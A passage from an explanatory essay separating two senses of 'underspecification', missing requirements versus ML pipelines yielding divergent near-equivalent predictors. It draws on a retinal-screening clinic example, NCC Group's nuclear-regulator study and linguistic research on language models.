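Meeting the first requirement changes which predictors score well. Suppose 5% of the examples in the held-out test are vibrating motors with working cooling. A model that treats every vibration as a cooling fault gets all of them wrong and scores at most 95%. If better models score 99%, it drops out of the near-equivalent set. The second requirement has no such effect until somebody tests the model for it or builds it into training.

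Heyn and colleagues also derive tests from their diagram. For example, engineers could provoke cooling faults at different room temperatures and check that the model detects them equally often. The paper shows how to derive such requirements and tests, but leaves it to future research to determine how much more robust they would make the model.

### Writers who keep the two apart

Some authors discuss both problems in one sentence without merging them. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study in prostate cancer, examines how underspecification in the pipeline relates to "violations of clinically expected requirements" in a model that predicts patients' risk.

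The study's methods include shape constraints, which restrict how a model's output may respond to its input. For instance, engineers can ensure that predicted risk never falls as a measure of disease severity rises. Because stating the rule and enforcing it are separate steps, researchers can train a model with and without the constraint and measure what enforcement adds.

Teney and colleagues are just as precise. They call a task underspecified when a requirement "cannot be deduced from the data", as when both an object and its background predict the label. They deliberately link the two problems through a sound inference that developers will often have to supply knowledge of the task, because larger datasets and networks won't provide it on their own.

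NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear safety regulator, the ONR, distinguishes the two meanings less carefully in its summary than elsewhere. The summary first criticises "a general lack of specification of expected behaviour" in AI applications. It then attributes the limits of testing to the technology's "black-box nature and its under-specification". Someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that fuller requirements would make testing much more effective.

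The body of the study gives a more complicated account, with separate headings for incomplete requirements and for the weak connection between what designers intend and what a model does. Requirements are incomplete because tasks such as recognising objects involve judgement, and there may be no single correct answer for each input. The connection is weak because, except in the simplest models, nobody can predict how a change to the data or the training will alter a model's behaviour. Trying to correct one error can therefore introduce others.

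NCC Group gives another reason why tests prove so little. A camera can produce an enormous number of pictures, and a model's answer can change abruptly between two that look alike. Passing tests on two pictures therefore gives little assurance about the cases in between. This would be true even if the requirements were complete and every training run produced the same model. The summary uses the word loosely, which distracts from this obstacle, one unrelated to either meaning of underspecification.

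### One word in several fields

Writers confuse the problems partly because "specification" already had several meanings before machine learning gave it another.

| Field | What people specify | What "underspecified" means | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | What a system must do | Required behaviour is unstated or imprecise | Ask, decide and write it down |
| Machine-learning pipelines | Which predictors training may return | Equally good predictors behave differently elsewhere | Add data, constraints or stress tests |
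| Regression analysis | The variables and form of an equation | The equation leaves out a variable that matters | Add the variable |
| Linguistics | The meaning of a sentence | The words alone don't fully convey the message | Use the context, or ask the speaker |

The statistical meaning is the most likely to mislead, because D'Amour and colleagues also use "model specification" for the family of functions that a pipeline searches. Suppose the program that counts bleeds measured only v, the number of dark spots. It would report bv, and the vendor's clean photographs would force b to equal 1. A statistician could call this equation underspecified because it leaves out the colour of the spots, but the pipeline isn't underspecified, since it has exactly one solution. At the clinic, that solution would report three bleeds in a healthy eye with three specks of dust.

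The vendor then adds the missing variable u, the number of blood-coloured spots, and the program reports au + bv. The family now contains a good predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0. But on clean photographs u always equals v, so any pair with a + b = 1 fits them perfectly. Adding u removes underspecification in the statistician's sense but creates it in the machine-learning sense. FinRegLab's definition refers to causes that the model doesn't account for, so it fits the statistician's sense much better than it fits the paper it summarises.

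Linguists use "underspecification" without implying that anything is wrong. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives the example "Don't spend too much", which doesn't specify what the listener should avoid spending. People understand such sentences from the context, and leaving things out keeps speech short. Underspecification is also broader than ambiguity, in which a sentence has several readings. An underspecified sentence may have only one reading, with a detail left to fill in.

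Language models don't always distinguish underspecified sentences from more specified ones. Wildenburg and colleagues collected 2,123 underspecified sentences and paired each with a fuller version. They put each pair into a text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified, then tested whether a model assigned the text a higher probability when the labels were correct than when they were swapped. The best model, Mistral 7B, did so 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, which didn't prompt the models to look for missing information, they interpreted underspecified sentences much as they interpreted the fuller ones. These were small models from 2023 or earlier, and most had no training in following instructions, so the figures don't describe current chatbots.

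Three of the meanings can apply to one prompt. Suppose the clinic asks a language model for "a short letter". A linguist would call the phrase underspecified, because "short" could mean 50 words or 300. The prompt is also missing a requirement if the clinic needs letters under 150 words to fit its forms. And the pipeline behind the model is underspecified if retraining with another seed would produce an equally capable model that writes much longer or shorter letters.

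However, clearer language doesn't ensure that a request is complete. The instruction "Write a letter of at most 150 words" is clear about length but includes no request for advice about sudden loss of sight.

The policy paper *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a system "what exactly its designers would like it to do". It compares failures to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. His wish was poorly stated, which is the first of the two problems. But "conveying" can also mean that the message is received. If the vendor states the right aim and trains on correct labels, and the model still learns to count dust, a reader could fairly conclude that the vendor failed to convey its aim. CSET's definition is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish a badly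 stated aim from one that couldn't be conveyed through the training data.

The two problems are also easy to confuse because a clinic usually learns of either one in the same way, from a patient, a complaint or an audit. The clinic can't tell from a single missed case of retinopathy whether the contract lacked a clause or the vendor happened to ship a bad copy of the model. In both cases a consultant can correctly advise the clinic to "specify more", but that could mean writing a clause, labelling photographs or adding a constraint to the training, which are jobs for different people.

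### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the clinic hears that its model misses disease because it is "underspecified", and concludes that the contract was not detailed enough. Its manager spends three months expanding the contract from five pages to forty, adding terms that the model must not rely on dust, glare or the make of the camera. The vendor signs, but trains on the same data and runs the same tests as before, so the share of copies that perform well on the clinic's camera does not change.

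The forty pages may help the clinic get its money back, and a tester could use them to decide what to look for. But they protect patients only if somebody acts on them, for example by photographing eyes through a dusty lens. Meanwhile, the clinic may be less watchful because it believes it has dealt with the problem.

The opposite mistake is to retrain models when the parties haven't agreed on what the models should do. Suppose that 60 of the clinic's next 1,000 patients have a single tiny bleed, and that specialists disagree about whether such patients need a referral. The vendor trains 50 copies of its model and finds that each copy refers between 18 and 42 of the 60. Measuring this spread was expensive, and the vendor still has no way to tell whether 18 or 42 is better.

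The vendor might average the copies or ship the middle one. Either way, the vendor would settle a medical question by arithmetic, without anyone weighing the harm of a late diagnosis against the use of scarce appointments. If the specialists first decided whether a tiny bleed justifies a referral, the 50 copies would become useful, because the vendor could choose the ones that best matched that decision.

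This mistake is more dangerous when safety engineers install several systems in case one fails. NCC Group notes that small changes in training, such as presenting the data in a different order, may make two AI systems fail on different occasions. The effect is unpredictable, so each version needs its own tests. NCC Group considers incomplete requirements and incorrect training data much more significant causes of simultaneous failure, and these may call for systems that differ more deeply.

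Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that each of two systems fails on 1% of occasions. If the failures are independent, both fail together on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of occasions, or once in 10,000. But if both fail because nobody wrote a requirement for some situation that arises on 1% of occasions, they fail together once in 100. An engineer who relied on retraining for protection would have overestimated the safety of the pair a hundredfold.

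### A question that separates the two

One question usually exposes a wrong diagnosis: if everyone agreed on the right output for every input, would the problem remain?

Agreeing on what the system should do would not solve the epidemic forecaster's problem. Everyone already agrees that the right forecast is the number of people who will fall ill, and the early counts still fit two very different predictions. Agreement would not solve the problem in the motor example either, because nobody disputes which motors have faulty cooling. It might well solve the problem for a travel adviser built on a language model. If the developers had never discussed whether the adviser should mention visas, agreeing that it should would give them an instruction to add to the prompt, and many models would follow it.

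The patients with a tiny bleed are a case of both kinds of underspecification. Even if the specialists agreed on what the model should do, the 50 copies would still differ in how often they did it. The clinic needs to settle what the model should do first, and then find a better way to select copies.

"Everyone" has to include the people who build the system. When the clinic knew that its camera was different but the vendor didn't, the requirement was missing from their agreement, even though the clinic's staff had no doubts about it.

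If the problem would remain, the pipeline isn't necessarily underspecified. The labels may be wrong, the model may be incapable of the task, or the training data may reward the wrong behaviour in every copy. The vendor can then train several copies and compare them on a stress test. The question about agreement comes first because it takes almost no effort and the stress test needs agreed answers.

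The question is whether people would agree on the right output for any particular case if they were shown it. Specialists can do that for most retinal photographs, even though they can't define a bleed in pixels. The objection that nobody could ever agree on the right output for every input applies only if someone has to list all those outputs. NCC Group points out that if developers could work out the expected behaviour in every case, they could probably build the system without AI.

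The wording needs a small change for tasks with many good answers. Thousands of different letters would satisfy the clinic, so the question should be whether the problem would remain if everyone agreed on which letters were acceptable. Sometimes all of them are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may leave a behaviour out of a prompt because they don't care about it. The omission then simply leaves the model free to do either, although users may still be annoyed if its behaviour changes from one day to the next.

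### When the broad meaning is useful

The broad meaning is useful, particularly at the start of an investigation. Someone who has just found a harmful output rarely knows whether a requirement was missing or a pipeline returned the wrong predictor. "Underspecified" is a convenient name for behaviour that nobody had settled in advance, and it can prompt a team to examine both the requirements and the training.

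The gap definition by D'Amour and Heller also improves on the 2020 original by starting from what practitioners need, which directs attention to the differences that could do harm. A pipeline meets the 2020 definition if its predictors differ after a shift, even when the difference doesn't matter to anyone. D'Amour and Heller also expect the work to be iterative, since a system's requirements and the world around it keep changing. A stress test may reveal a need that nobody had expressed, and the new requirement may then call for another stress test. Developers who treat the two problems as entirely separate could miss that connection.

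The distinction may make little practical difference to people who build on somebody else's language model. They can't retrain the model or inspect its pipeline, but they can list what they need, check outputs against the list and change the prompt. Those steps help whether a bad default came from an oversight or from chance in the developer's training.

The term "underspecified" is too broad once somebody has to assign or pay for a remedy. If an auditor reports only that the clinic's model is "underspecified", the clinic may call its lawyers while the vendor orders more computing time. The auditor could prevent this by adding one sentence on what is missing, such as a decision about patients with tiny bleeds, or 300 labelled photographs from the clinic's camera.
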